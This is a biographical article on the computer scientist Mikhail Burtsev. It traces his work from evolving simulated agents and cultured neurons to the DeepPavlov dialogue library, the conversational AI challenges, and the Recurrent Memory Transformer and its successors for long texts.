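# Mikhail Burtsev: a professional biography, from artificial life to memory-augmented transformers

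## Who is Mikhail Burtsev, and what did he study before language models?

Mikhail Burtsev is a Russian computer scientist who works on neural networks with memory. He founded DeepPavlov, an open-source project for conversational AI, in Moscow, and co-developed the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which lets a language model read very long texts. He is now a fellow of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. Before he turned to language, he spent about fifteen years working with simulated creatures and living nerve cells to study how purposeful behaviour, cooperation and memory can arise without being designed.

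Much of Burtsev's early work belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution and adaptive behaviour by building them in computer simulations. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Artificial Life Evolutionary Models*, the field took shape in the late 1980s on the assumption that an organism's logic can be separated from its material. The simulated creatures, called agents, sense their surroundings, act, and may reproduce or die. An evolutionary algorithm copies the more successful candidates in a population, with small random changes, over many generations. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training or simulated evolution sets the strengths ("weights") of the connections. The transformer, which matters later in Burtsev's career, is the neural network design behind current language models. It uses a mechanism called attention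 to let each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on the others in a text.

### Posts

The London Institute's profile *Mikhail Burtsev* lists his posts in order but without years. Most of the years below come from his publications, so they show when he was working somewhere but seldom when he arrived or left. An entry has no year if neither the profile nor the papers give one.

- **Moscow Power Engineering Institute:** student of microelectronics.
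- **Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, Moscow:** doctorate in 2005; preprints from 2000 to 2007.
- **Anokhin Institute of Normal Physiology, Moscow:** senior research post, held in 2012.
- **Kurchatov Institute, Moscow:** senior research post, held in 2012 and 2013; at some point head of the neuroscience department.
- **Cambridge:** visiting research positions.
- **Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT):** founder and head of the Neural Nets and Deep Learning Laboratory; first contact in 2015.
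- **Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), Moscow:** Scientific Director.
- **London Institute for Mathematical Sciences:** Landau AI Fellow, with an appointment at the London School of Economics that LSE's *Mikhail Burtsev* page dates from December 2024 to November 2027.

Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical papers, lists the Keldysh preprints on its page *Burtsev, Mikhail Sergeevich*. A 2012 paper on cultured neurons gives both the Anokhin and Kurchatov institutes as Burtsev's address, so his posts there overlapped.

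### Motivation in a row of cells

Burtsev's doctoral adviser was Vladimir Red'ko, a senior researcher at the Keldysh Institute whose *cv 2001* lists adaptive behaviour, artificial life and the evolution of animal cognition among his interests. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Mikhail S. Burtsev* gives the title of his 2005 dissertation as "The study of new types of self-organization and the emergence of behavioral strategies".

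By then Burtsev and Red'ko had worked together for at least five years. In 2000 they and Roman Gusarev issued a preprint on how purposeful behaviour could evolve. The English account that followed, *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, tied purpose to motivation, a number that expresses how strongly an agent tends towards a goal at a given moment.

Their world is a row of 900 cells, with room for one agent in each. Grass sprouts at random and lasts 20 time steps. An agent sees its own cell and the two beside it. It carries a store of energy, R, and dies when the store runs out. Resting costs one unit of energy, eating two, moving four, and jumping or mating twenty, while a portion of grass yields 200. Two motivations follow from the store:

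- motivation to find food = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)
- motivation to mate = min(R/R₁, 1)

R₀ is 10,000 units, the "optimal" store, and R₁ is 5,000, the level best suited to reproduction. An agent with 2,500 units has a food motivation of 0.75 and a mating motivation of 0.5. At 10,000 units, its food motivation is 0 and its mating motivation is 1.

The agent's neural network has nine inputs: food in each of the three visible cells, the presence of a neighbour on either side, each neighbour's motivation to mate (visible, like a colour), and the agent's own two motivations. Seven output neurons represent resting, moving left or right, jumping, eating, and mating with either neighbour, and the agent takes the action with the strongest output. Every input connects to every output neuron, and the resulting 63 weights form the genome. A child inherits each weight at random from one parent or the other,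 and mutation then shifts it by up to 0.05 in either direction.

Burtsev and colleagues gave the first 200 agents instincts to eat or approach visible grass, to try to mate with a neighbour, and to jump away when hemmed in on both sides. The weights from the two motivations started at zero. The researchers then ran the evolution with the motivation inputs working and with them suppressed. When grass had a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in a cell at each step, both populations died out. At 1 in 200, only the population with motivations survived. At 1 in 20, both survived, and the one with motivations ended up larger.

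The evolved wiring explains the difference. Agents without motivations followed three reflexes: eat food in sight, mate with any neighbour, otherwise rest. Evolution added only the resting rule. Agents with motivations kept the same reflexes but had a second level of control above them, which suppressed mating when energy was low and allowed it when energy was high. Hungry agents therefore stopped wasting energy on mating attempts.

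"Purposeful" is a strong word for this result. The researchers wrote the motivation formulas by hand, so only the formulas' connections had to evolve. They presented example runs without counting how often each outcome occurred. Still, the experiment shows that a simple hierarchy of control can evolve from a flat set of reflexes, and that this hierarchy can determine whether a population survives. *The model of evolutionary emergence of purposeful adaptive behavior* (Burtsev, 2002), a sequel he wrote alone, addressed the development of a hierarchy of goals.

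### Cooperation without a list of strategies

Cooperation is an old puzzle in evolutionary biology, because an animal that helps others puts itself at a disadvantage to a selfish one. Researchers usually test explanations with game theory. They write down a few strategies and the payoff when each meets another, then work out which one spreads. Science News' *Generous Players* recounts a famous computer tournament won by tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. But such a tournament can only test strategies that somebody has thought of and entered.

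Burtsev and Peter Turchin, who studies how complex societies evolve, let strategies evolve from basic components instead of choosing them in advance. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (*Nature*, 2006), they gave their agents a limited set of senses, a set of elementary actions and a neural network connecting the two. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), an article on the evolutionary biology blog The Panda's Thumb, describes the model in detail.

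The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells whose opposite edges join. Each cell receives a fixed amount of food at intervals, regardless of what the agents do. Any number of agents can share a cell, so the limiting resource is food rather than space.

An agent faces in one direction and senses food and other agents in its own cell and in the cells ahead, to the left and to the right, but not behind it. It also senses its own reserve of resources, so hunger can affect what it does. Each agent carries a marker, a string of ten integers that identifies its lineage, and can sense the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between its own marker and another agent's.

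A single layer of weighted connections links these senses to the actions. At the start, the only nonzero weights make an agent step forward if food lies ahead, eat if food lies in its own cell, and otherwise divide. The first agents therefore don't respond to the sight of another agent, although the model allows one agent to attack another and take its resources.

Every action except eating drains the reserve. An agent reproduces without a partner by dividing, and the offspring appears in the same cell with half the parent's reserve and the parent's marker. It also inherits the parent's weights, though mutation may change some of them. When mutation moves a weight away from zero, it connects a sense to an action, so a stimulus that previously had no effect can now trigger a flight or an attack. Agents whose weights keep them fed long enough to divide leave descendants.

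Turchin and Burtsev ran the model with the markers invisible and with them visible. Six strategies evolved.

| Strategy | Markers | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | invisible | never attacks, and tries to escape from other agents |
| Hawk | invisible | crosses into other cells to attack and rob their occupants |
| Bourgeois | invisible | stays in its home cell, attacks intruders, ignores agents next door |
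| Cooperative dove | visible | leaves a cell that holds similar agents, so as not to compete with them for food; ignores dissimilar ones |
| Raven | visible | leaves similar agents in peace in the same way, but attacks dissimilar ones |
| Starling | visible | lives in one cell with similar agents, and the group attacks intruders together |

Which of these strategies could evolve depended on the food supply. In simulations without markers, only hawks and doves evolved when food was scarce, because a cell could not support an agent that stayed there to raise offspring. With more food, the bourgeois strategy took over the population. Ravens could survive in poor cells, but starlings needed cells with enough food for several agents at once.

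Turchin and Burtsev concluded that cooperation can evolve from very sparse assumptions, provided that agents can perceive heritable markers on one another. They did not think this refuted game theory. Dove, hawk and bourgeois, strategies that theorists had already postulated, arose in their model without anyone specifying them. The starlings' joint defence was new, and a model with a fixed list of strategies cannot explain how a strategy originates.

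The designers still chose the agents' senses and actions, which limited what could evolve. Packs of hunters never appeared, most likely because the agents, as The Panda's Thumb reports, had no means of travelling as a group. The cooperation that did evolve depended heavily on the markers. An offspring starts life beside its parent and with its parent's marker, so an agent that spares or defends others with a similar marker will often be sparing or defending relatives. This places the result close to kin selection, the established theory that helping behaviour can spread when it benefits relatives, because they share the helper's genes. The simulation leaves open the harder question of how cooperation might evolve among unrelated agents.

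### Living neurons

Burtsev published one more artificial life study at the Keldysh Institute, a 2007 preprint with S. A. Krivenko on how strategies of ageing emerge. By 2012 he was working on neuronal cultures, which are networks of nerve cells grown in a dish on electrodes that can record their signals and stimulate them. With the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin and eight others, he surveyed computer models of these networks in *A review of computational models of neuronal cultures in vitro* (Anokhin et al., 2012). They recommended the cultures as a convenient way to check theories of neural networks against real cells.

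Burtsev also co-authored an experimental paper on training cultured neurons from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory (Pimashkin, Gladkov and colleagues, 2012, *Experimental model of neuronal network learning in dissociated hippocampal cultures*). Researchers could already condition cultured cells to respond to an electrical stimulus through one chosen electrode, but the learned responses were unstable and hard to reproduce. The new conditioning method described in the paper made these responses steadier and more repeatable.

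A set of Russian-language conference slides by Demin and Burtsev, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, from 2014 or later, shows the purpose of this work most plainly. They described "neuroanimats", robots controlled by a network of living neurons. The entire "brain" of a neuroanimat could be recorded and stimulated, whereas no existing method could record the whole system in an animal at the level of single cells while it learned. Demin and Burtsev acknowledged the big drawback that nobody had a reliable way to train a neuroanimat. They answered "Why not? Let's try together!" to the question of whether a general artificial intelligence was possible, and they hoped that understanding learning at the level of cells would yield new algorithms for AI.

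### Memory that evolved

At the Kurchatov Institute, Burtsev also returned to evolving agents, this time with Konstantin Lakhman. They started from a weakness of standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state of its surroundings. An animal with several goals needs memory because it must often act differently in the same situation, depending on what it has just done. *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (Lakhman and Burtsev, 2012) gave the first results, and *Short-Term Memory Mechanisms in the Goal-Directed Behavior of the Neural Network Agents* (Lakhman and Burtsev, 2013) gave a fuller analysis.

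The environment is a string of eight bits, so it has 256 possible states, and at each step the agent can flip one bit. A goal is a particular sequence of flips, and longer sequences earn larger rewards. Once an agent has collected a reward, that reward drops to zero and takes 30 steps to recover in full, so an agent gains little by repeating one short goal throughout its 250-step life. The agent sees only the eight bits and gets no information about its rewards, which affect only its chance of becoming a parent.

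Each run covered 5,000 generations of 250 agents. The first networks had a single neuron between input and output, and networks grew when mutation duplicated a neuron and all its connections. Both neurons kept the original incoming weights and half of each outgoing weight, so their combined effect matched that of the original neuron until later mutations changed them. Connections could loop back, so activity at one step influenced the next. The weights stayed fixed during an agent's life.

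A network without memory always responds to the same state in the same way. Lakhman and Burtsev therefore looked for agents that took different actions in the same state at different times. To measure how far back the memory reached, they compared the states that had led up to two such actions and counted the steps back to the first difference. The longest memory they found covered at least 4 past states in the 2012 paper and at least 10 in the 2013 paper. These figures are for the best cases, so they don't show how much a typical agent remembered.

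The agents evolved two memory mechanisms. In the more capable one, signals circulated through the looping connections and combined with what the agent currently sensed, and a small group of neurons switched between silence and full activity depending on which action came next. The other worked as a timer. One neuron's output slowly fell, and when it dropped below a threshold, it stopped inhibiting a second neuron, which triggered the next part of the behaviour. This cruder mechanism could span up to 30 past states. Both mechanisms held memory in activity passed from step to step, a principle later used in the Recurrent Memory Transformer. Some agents benefited from memory by alternating between two cycles of actions, so that the rewards on one cycle recovered while they worked through the other.

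The pair also compared agents evolved in stable environments with agents evolved in noisy ones, where a bit sometimes flipped by itself. They used 18 goal densities, with 20 random environments per density and 10 runs of evolution per environment. The agents from noisy environments collected significantly more reward, even when tested without noise. Lakhman and Burtsev attributed this to selection for behaviour that works from many starting points. With too much noise, however, evolution broke down.

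For the 2013 paper they removed neurons one at a time, as in a lesion study. Some removals ruined the agent's performance, others made no difference, and the most informative left the best score intact but lowered the average. One agent settled into the same cycle of actions from every starting state. After it lost a single neuron of this last kind, its behaviour split into several cycles, all of which its ancestors had used. The neuron had kept the agent from returning to those older cycles and led it to a better one.

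Lakhman and Burtsev planned to add learning within an agent's lifetime, but Burtsev's direction soon changed. In an interview, *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, he said his connection with MIPT began with a 2015 voyage along the Volga, where participants discussed which technologies might open new markets for Russian companies. They went on to talk about personal assistants and how poorly computers understood the people talking to them.

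## What did he build in Moscow at MIPT and AIRI?

The Volga voyage was part of the "Foresight Fleet", a discussion forum that the Agency for Strategic Initiatives ran under Russia's National Technology Initiative (NTI). The NTI is a state programme meant to help Russian companies lead new world markets. In *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, Burtsev recalled the main argument on board, which was that established markets are extremely hard to enter but new technologies open new ones. Personal assistants looked like one such market because neural networks were getting better at language. The participants' plan became iPavlov, a project at MIPT in partnership with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

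### The laboratory and iPavlov

Burtsev's laboratory at MIPT had three tasks under iPavlov: write an open library for building dialogue systems, research natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers), and solve specific business problems.

The project received 500 million roubles in 2017 from Sberbank and the Russian Venture Company, a state investment fund, according to ICT.Moscow's *Co-founder and former head of the business department of the iPavlov AI* (2020). That September the lab switched on its first NVIDIA DGX-1, a $149,000 server for training neural networks. Burtsev said in Sputnik's *Russian University Launches Supercomputer for 'Conversational' Intelligence* (2017) that good equipment would let the lab solve practical problems it could not otherwise attempt. Sberbank also supplied records of conversations as training data. The bank was probably interested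 in automating customer service, since ICT.Moscow's *iPavlov* page lists call-centre employees and consultants among the people such a system might replace.

The lab also had to find people, and from 2015 to 2019 it held six scientific hackathons called DeepHack, each lasting a week. By DeepPavlov's count, they drew about 1,000 participants and 40 leading researchers. Some participants went on to work with the lab, including Dmitry Karpov, who won the DeepHack.Chat event, began a doctorate at MIPT in 2019 and joined the lab's team for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition.

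### How DeepPavlov handles a request

The lab published the first version of its open library, DeepPavlov, at the beginning of 2018. Burtsev, Seliverstov and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepPavlov* that the field needed it because researchers had few open dialogue systems to start from and could not easily reuse one another's code. Anyone who wanted to improve on the best system therefore had to rebuild it first.

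The smallest building block in DeepPavlov is a model, which does one job, such as finding names in a sentence. It may be a neural network, another kind of machine-learning system or a set of hand-written rules. Developers join models into a skill, which takes in text and returns text, and can combine several skills into an agent. (In Burtsev's early work, "agent" meant a simulated creature.) A skill manager selects which skill should answer.

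Suppose a user types "Book a cheap Itallian restaurant for tonight". A bot assembled from DeepPavlov's parts could deal with the request in four steps:

1. **Correct the spelling.** A model changes "Itallian" to "Italian" with the help of a dictionary and statistics about common errors.
2. **Recognise the intent.** A neural network sorts the sentence into one of several known types of request, here a restaurant booking.
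3. **Extract the details.** Another network picks out "cheap", "Italian" and "tonight". A fuzzy search then matches them to values the system knows, even when the wording is slightly off.
4. **Choose a reply.** A further network considers the conversation so far and predicts the best response, perhaps a question about the number of guests.

If the user then asks who invented pizza, the skill manager should switch to a skill that searches Wikipedia for answers.

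The benchmark results show that by 2018 recognising a short request was close to solved, but deciding what to say next was still hard. On a standard set of requests with seven intents, DeepPavlov scored 99.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Services from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and others scored between 97.6 and 98.7. DeepPavlov's entity recogniser, which finds names and similar details, matched the best published systems. Its Russian spelling corrector scored only 52.9, well behind Yandex's 69.6 but far ahead of the free program GNU Aspell at 30.7. Its booking-style bot predicted the correct response 55% of the time, and the best rival in the comparison managed 55.6% on a different split of the same data. A reply can be good without matching the recorded one, so these figures probably understate how usable the bots were.

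The skill manager was also unfinished, and Burtsev and colleagues listed models for it among their priorities for future work. The first release therefore had the parts of a multi-skill assistant but little to coordinate them.

In the 2020 interview Burtsev said, without giving a total, that the number of users had grown steadily for two years and that about half of installations were in the United States and 20–30% in Russia.

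### The Conversational AI Challenges

There is no agreed way to measure how good a bot is at small talk, whereas a bot that makes bookings can be judged by whether the booking succeeds. Burtsev thought the field needed academic competitions, and GitNation's speaker biography credits him with proposing the series that followed. Its first two rounds took place at NIPS (later NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference.

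MIPT joined with the Université de Montréal, McGill University and Carnegie Mellon University for the first challenge, in 2017. Burtsev's co-authors on the official account included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. According to an entrant's report, *The RLLChatbot* (2018), each conversation took place on Telegram and began with a random paragraph from a news article. The human judges did not know whether they were talking to a bot or another person. They could vote individual replies up or down, and a bot's result was its average score over all its conversations. The organisers released the conversations as an open data set.

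The 2018 challenge, which Facebook AI Research helped organise, gave each speaker a few invented traits, such as being left-handed, instead of news to discuss. The two speakers had to get to know each other. According to *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), the organisers first scored the bots automatically on how well they predicted the words of real replies, how often they ranked the real reply first among several candidates, and how much their own words overlapped with the real ones. People then chatted with the bots and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4.

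*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) reports that automatic scoring and human judging produced different winners among the 23 entrants. The company Hugging Face won the automatic rounds by a wide margin, but the judges ranked it second, behind a team called Lost in Conversation. The bot that best imitates recorded conversations may not be the one people most enjoy talking to, so automatic scores could not replace human judges.

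The third challenge, at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2020, dealt with the narrower problem of ambiguous questions. A good assistant should notice when a question is ambiguous and ask what the user means before it answers. In *ConvAI3*, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), including Burtsev, asked entrants to work out when a system should ask for clarification and how it should produce the clarifying question.

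### DREAM and the Alexa Prize

The lab entered competitions as well as organising them. In the Alexa Prize, university teams build "socialbots" that chat with owners of Amazon's Alexa devices, who rate the conversation out of 5. To win the grand prize, a $1 million research grant, a bot must score at least 4.0 with the judges and keep at least two-thirds of its final-round conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes, according to Amazon Science's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020).

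In June 2019 Amazon chose ten teams for the Alexa Prize from more than 375 applications, according to DeepPavlov's *Team selected for Alexa Prize competition* (2019); Burtsev later put the number of applications at 350. MIPT's team, DREAM, was led by Yuri Kuratov, a researcher in the lab, and received a $250,000 grant like the others.

DREAM ran on DeepPavlov Agent, software that added the coordination the first DeepPavlov release lacked. *DREAM technical report for the Alexa Prize 2019*, by Kuratov, Yusupov and colleagues, gives the example of a user who says they plan to go to the theatre next weekend. About a dozen programs called annotators mark up the sentence. One restores the punctuation, and others look for names, emotions or insults. A skill selector then uses hand-written rules to choose which of more than 25 skills should try to reply.

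Each chosen skill produces a candidate response. One sends the user's plan to COMeT, a language model that generates common-sense facts, which predicts what a theatre-goer needs to do beforehand. COMeT returns "buy the tickets", and the skill uses a template to turn this into "Did you buy the tickets?" Another skill might offer a scripted line about films or a comment retrieved from Reddit. A response selector then picks one candidate to send to the user. All the parts share a record of the conversation, so each skill can use what the others have stored.

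This design lets developers add or repair a skill without changing the rest, but it relies heavily on the response selector. For most of the competition, DREAM ranked candidate replies with a hand-tuned formula. The team later labelled 3,400 replies as appropriate or inappropriate and trained a model on them. The correlation between the selector's scores and the human labels rose from 0.28 to 0.33, which is still a weak match with human judgement.

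DREAM held about 100,000 conversations with users in the United States. Its average rating rose from about 3.0 in December 2019 to about 3.4 in the last two weeks of April 2020, and its conversations became 50% longer. In January, though, the rating fell to 2.97, and the bot went offline twice after runs of poorly rated conversations. The team suspected that the start of the pandemic had contributed to a dip in February. It didn't begin A/B tests, which compare two versions of a bot over the same period, until spring, so its explanations for earlier changes are educated guesses based mostly on timing.

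DREAM was one of six semifinalists and finished with an average of 3.39. It was not among the five teams Amazon took to the final.

Kuratov and colleagues concluded that "All generative models failed", referring to programs that compose their own replies. They thought published models such as GPT-2 were promising in the laboratory but did not work well enough with real users. Scripts and retrieved replies were duller but safer. Their judgement was fair for the models of early 2020 but no longer holds.

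The lab entered again in 2020–21, this time with Dilyara Baymurzina as a team leader and Burtsev as faculty member. In *DREAM Technical Report for the Alexa Prize 4*, Baymurzina, Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a bot that relied even more on scripts. They built the Dialogue Flow Framework, a tool that lets developers define a conversation as a network of states with conditions for moving between them. They also gave scripted skills priority when the bot chose a reply. Ratings improved after the team added scripts on travel, animals, food, sport and music.

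The second DREAM also reached the semifinals. Its scripts worked while the bot led the conversation, which Baymurzina and colleagues likened to browsing prerecorded videos, but they usually disappointed users who took the lead. More than half of all conversations ended right after the user started the bot, and half of the rest had fewer than two dozen utterances. Ratings for long conversations rose considerably during the competition. The team suspected that the overall rating had lagged because they had worked on content and neglected the opening exchange.

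### What became of DeepPavlov

Olga Kairova, co-founder of the iPavlov project, explained in 2020 that the MIPT lab could not do business itself. A spin-off, iPavlov LLC, took over the commercial work. RUDN University's *"iPavlov" LLC* page describes the company as a strategic AI partner for the enterprises of Shvabe, a holding company within the state corporation Rostec.

DeepPavlov stayed at MIPT as an open-source project. The lab turned its competition bot into DeepPavlov Dream, an AI assistant with ready-made skills, and was still developing it in 2023. In 2020 and 2021, teams from the lab also won the English-language part of READ//ABLE, a Russian machine-reading contest.

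DeepPavlov's undated staff page, *Who We Are*, lists Burtsev as head and Daniel Kornev as chief product officer. Baymurzina, by then a senior researcher, worked in the applied team on classification and the automatic design of neural networks. Valentin Malykh, who had helped write the library and run the first two challenges, had moved to Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory.

Kuratov belonged to a separate team for fundamental research, along with Aydar Bulatov, a doctoral student who studied working memory in neural networks. In this smaller group, Burtsev returned to the subject he had explored with his evolved agents. In 2022, he, Kuratov and Bulatov introduced the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which carries information from one part of a long text to the next.

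### AIRI

Sberbank also backed the institute where Burtsev held his other senior post in Moscow. TASS reported that the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, announced it at the AI Journey conference as Russia's first non-profit academic institute for artificial intelligence, planned to open in January 2021. Gref said its main mission would be interdisciplinary research towards general artificial intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

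The result was the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI). In its 2022 annual report, AIRI described 2022 as its second year and gave its aim as finding uses for AI in difficult social, economic and scientific problems, a more practical aim than Gref's. It is legally an autonomous non-profit organisation, though OpenSanctions, a database of company and sanctions records, also classes it as a state-owned enterprise.

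Burtsev served as AIRI's Scientific Director, a post that the London Institute confirms but does not date.

Most of the known funding for Burtsev's Moscow research came from the Russian state or Sberbank. The 2018 DeepPavlov paper acknowledges the NTI and Sberbank, and the 2022 paper on the Recurrent Memory Transformer acknowledges a government grant. Foreign companies played a smaller part. Amazon paid for the two Alexa Prize entries, and Huawei commissioned projects from the lab. According to *Research collaboration with MIPT on Chatbot System development*, a note from the Finnish institute HIIT about its visiting researcher, the lab also had an academic partnership with Facebook AI and the status of an NVIDIA research centre.

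## How do his memory-augmented transformers work, and how well do they perform?

Burtsev's team at MIPT began with two weaknesses of the transformer. One is that attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about a million comparisons, and a text of 10,000 takes about 100 million.

The other weakness is in how a transformer stores information. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) per token and repeatedly mixes in information from the rest of the text, so facts about the whole text, such as its subject, have to share these vectors with facts about single words. In *Memory Transformer* (2020), Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues argued that this "blurs" the global facts and makes them harder to access.

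### Memory tokens

To address this, they put a few extra vectors, called memory tokens, in front of the text. These tokens don't represent words, but the transformer processes them like any other token. No one specifies what they should hold, so the model has to learn how to use them during training.

The team tested this on German-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A standard transformer scored 24.65, one with 10 memory tokens scored 25.07, and one with 20 scored 25.58. The gain was modest, but the trained model depended heavily on the tokens. When Burtsev and colleagues removed all 20, its score fell to 3.87. This drop doesn't prove the tokens held facts about the whole text, because the same model's score also fell to 7.51 when it received 30 tokens instead of 20.

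The Memory Transformer still read its whole input at once, so it did nothing about the cost of long texts.

### The Recurrent Memory Transformer

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, dealt with length by adding recurrence, which means passing a state from one step into the next, as the networks of Burtsev's evolved agents had done. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) reads a text as follows:

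1. Cut the text into segments of equal length.
2. Put memory tokens before the segment, for reading, and a second copy after it, for writing.
3. Run the transformer on the whole sequence.
4. Take the output at the write tokens and use it as the memory for the next segment.

If X(t) is segment number t and M(t) is the memory it receives, the update is:

[R(t), Y(t), M(t+1)] = Transformer([M(t), X(t), M(t)])

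Y(t) is the output for the text itself. R(t), the output at the read tokens, goes no further.

The memory tokens appear both before and after each segment because each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. The words in a segment can attend to the memory tokens before them, but those tokens cannot store anything from the words. The memory tokens at the end can attend to the whole segment, but words cannot use what they store until the model processes the next segment.

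Training uses backpropagation through time. Error signals from later segments travel back through the memory tokens and adjust how the model writes to memory in earlier segments. In the 2022 experiments, the signals went back at most four segments.

Since attention works only within a segment, a text ten times as long takes ten times as much computation, rather than a hundred times. The transformer stays the same, so researchers can add the memory to a model that is already trained.

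### What the first tests showed

RMT's main rival in 2022 was Transformer-XL, which also reads in segments but keeps a cache of the vectors that every layer produced for recent tokens. Bulatov and colleagues compared the two on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. The measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

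Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

| Model (segments of 150 tokens) | Vectors carried forward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 29.95 |
| RMT, 25 memory tokens | 25 | 24.85 |
| Transformer-XL, 75 cached positions | 1,200 | 24.68 |
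| Transformer-XL, 150 cached positions | 2,400 | 24.12 |
| Transformer-XL with 150 positions, plus 10 memory tokens | 2,410 | 23.99 |

Transformer-XL caches a vector for each position in all 16 layers, so a cache of 75 positions holds 1,200 vectors. RMT used 25 vectors, 48 times fewer, and came within 0.17 of Transformer-XL's score with that cache. This gap is smaller than the variation between RMT's own training runs (0.31). Transformer-XL predicted better than RMT when given a larger cache, and combining the two methods gave the best result.

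RMT did better than Transformer-XL on tasks that require exact recall over many segments. One task was to copy a sequence, with source and copy totalling 360 tokens. RMT made no errors even when the researchers cut these into nine segments, while Transformer-XL's performance fell to that of a model with no memory. On another task, solving quadratic equations spread over six segments, RMT got 99% right and Transformer-XL got 93%.

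In the same paper, most of RMT's benefit came from the first few memory tokens, and going from five to 50 added little. Training became unstable or ran out of graphics memory when the team combined larger memories with error signals that went back further. These are familiar problems of backpropagation through time. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes how the signals fade or explode over long chains of steps. It proposes having a separate transformer work out what the memory should contain at each point, so that the recurrent network only has to learn one update at a time. This method outperformed backpropagation through time on several kinds of recurrent network, but the experiments did not include RMT.

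### Two million tokens

RMT became known for retrieving facts from inputs of about two million tokens. In *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT* (2023), Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues added ten memory tokens to BERT, an existing language model. They trained it on inputs of one segment, then two, and so on up to seven, or about 3,500 tokens. Each input hid one or two facts, such as "Daniel went back to the hallway", in unrelated prose and ended with a question, such as where Daniel was. The trained model still retrieved the facts with high accuracy from 4,096 segments, or about two million tokens. The team estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model would need 29 times less computation at that length with RMT than with full attention.

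The experiment showed less than the title suggests. The model retained one or two short facts and discarded nearly everything else, which is far from understanding two million tokens. Bulatov and colleagues acknowledged that they had demonstrated such lengths only on specialised tasks, that the questions were trivial to spot because the filler came from a different source than the facts and questions, and that full attention might still do better given unlimited resources.

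Their less publicised tests support a cautious reading. Memory improved next-word prediction on scientific papers and formal mathematical proofs, but on the proofs, training on four or more segments brought no further gain on longer inputs. The team suspected that the memory mostly held the beginning of a lemma that a segment boundary had split, rather than the lemmas that the proof needed.

### BABILong

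Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) then created a harder test, *BABILong*, by scattering the sentences of 20 simple reasoning tasks through old books. For example, "Mary got the milk there" might appear many pages before "Mary travelled to the hallway", and the model has to identify where the milk is. Because books are long, the test can be almost any length.

The team tested more than 30 language models and found that popular ones effectively used only 10–20% of the text they could accept. GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens but answered single-fact questions well only up to about 16,000. Retrieval, in which a search program first picks out relevant passages, answered about 60% of single-fact questions correctly but failed on questions that needed several facts. For example, a search for "milk" finds the first sentence about Mary but easily misses the second. A 137-million-parameter RMT trained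 on texts of up to 16,000 tokens kept high accuracy on texts of up to 10 million.

The comparison favors RMT because Kuratov and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of each task, whereas GPT-4 had no such training. Mamba, a rival design that updates a fixed-size state at every token, scored best overall after the same kind of training, though it was too slow to test beyond 128,000 tokens. Much of RMT's lead over GPT-4 therefore came from task-specific training. The scores for general-purpose models also date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

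### A memory in every layer

RMT has to squeeze everything it keeps into a few vectors. Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, enlarged the store. In their design, ARMT, every layer has its own matrix A, which links keys to values much as a dictionary links words to definitions. After each segment, the layer turns its memory tokens into keys and values and writes them into the matrix:

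A(new) = A(old) + β (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here k is a key, v is its new value, and v̄ is the value that the matrix currently returns for that key. β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the update, φ is a fixed function, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors into a matrix. Suppose a key stands for Mary's location and currently returns "office", but the new segment has her in the garden. With β at 1, the update replaces "office" with "garden". The model then turns each token in the next segment into a query and uses it to retrieve a value from the matrix.

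ARMT answered 79.9% of single-fact BABILong questions correctly on inputs of 50 million tokens, after training on inputs of 16,000. After training on sequences of 50 key-value pairs, it still returned the latest value for a key after 500 updates. Its advantage over RMT seems to come from the matrix, because when Rodkin and colleagues gave each layer its own memory tokens without a matrix, the model stored no more than RMT.

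### Is recurrence too slow?

Graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once, but a recurrent model has to finish one segment before starting the next. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run more of ARMT's calculations in parallel. Kuratov worked on this paper, but Burtsev did not.

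In ARMT, a layer needs only the output of the layer below and its own memory from the previous segment to process a segment. So while segment 1 is in layer 3, segment 2 can be in layer 2 and segment 3 in layer 1. For a model with 16 layers and a text of 128 segments, this overlap reduces the number of consecutive steps from 2,048 to 143 and leaves the calculation otherwise the same.

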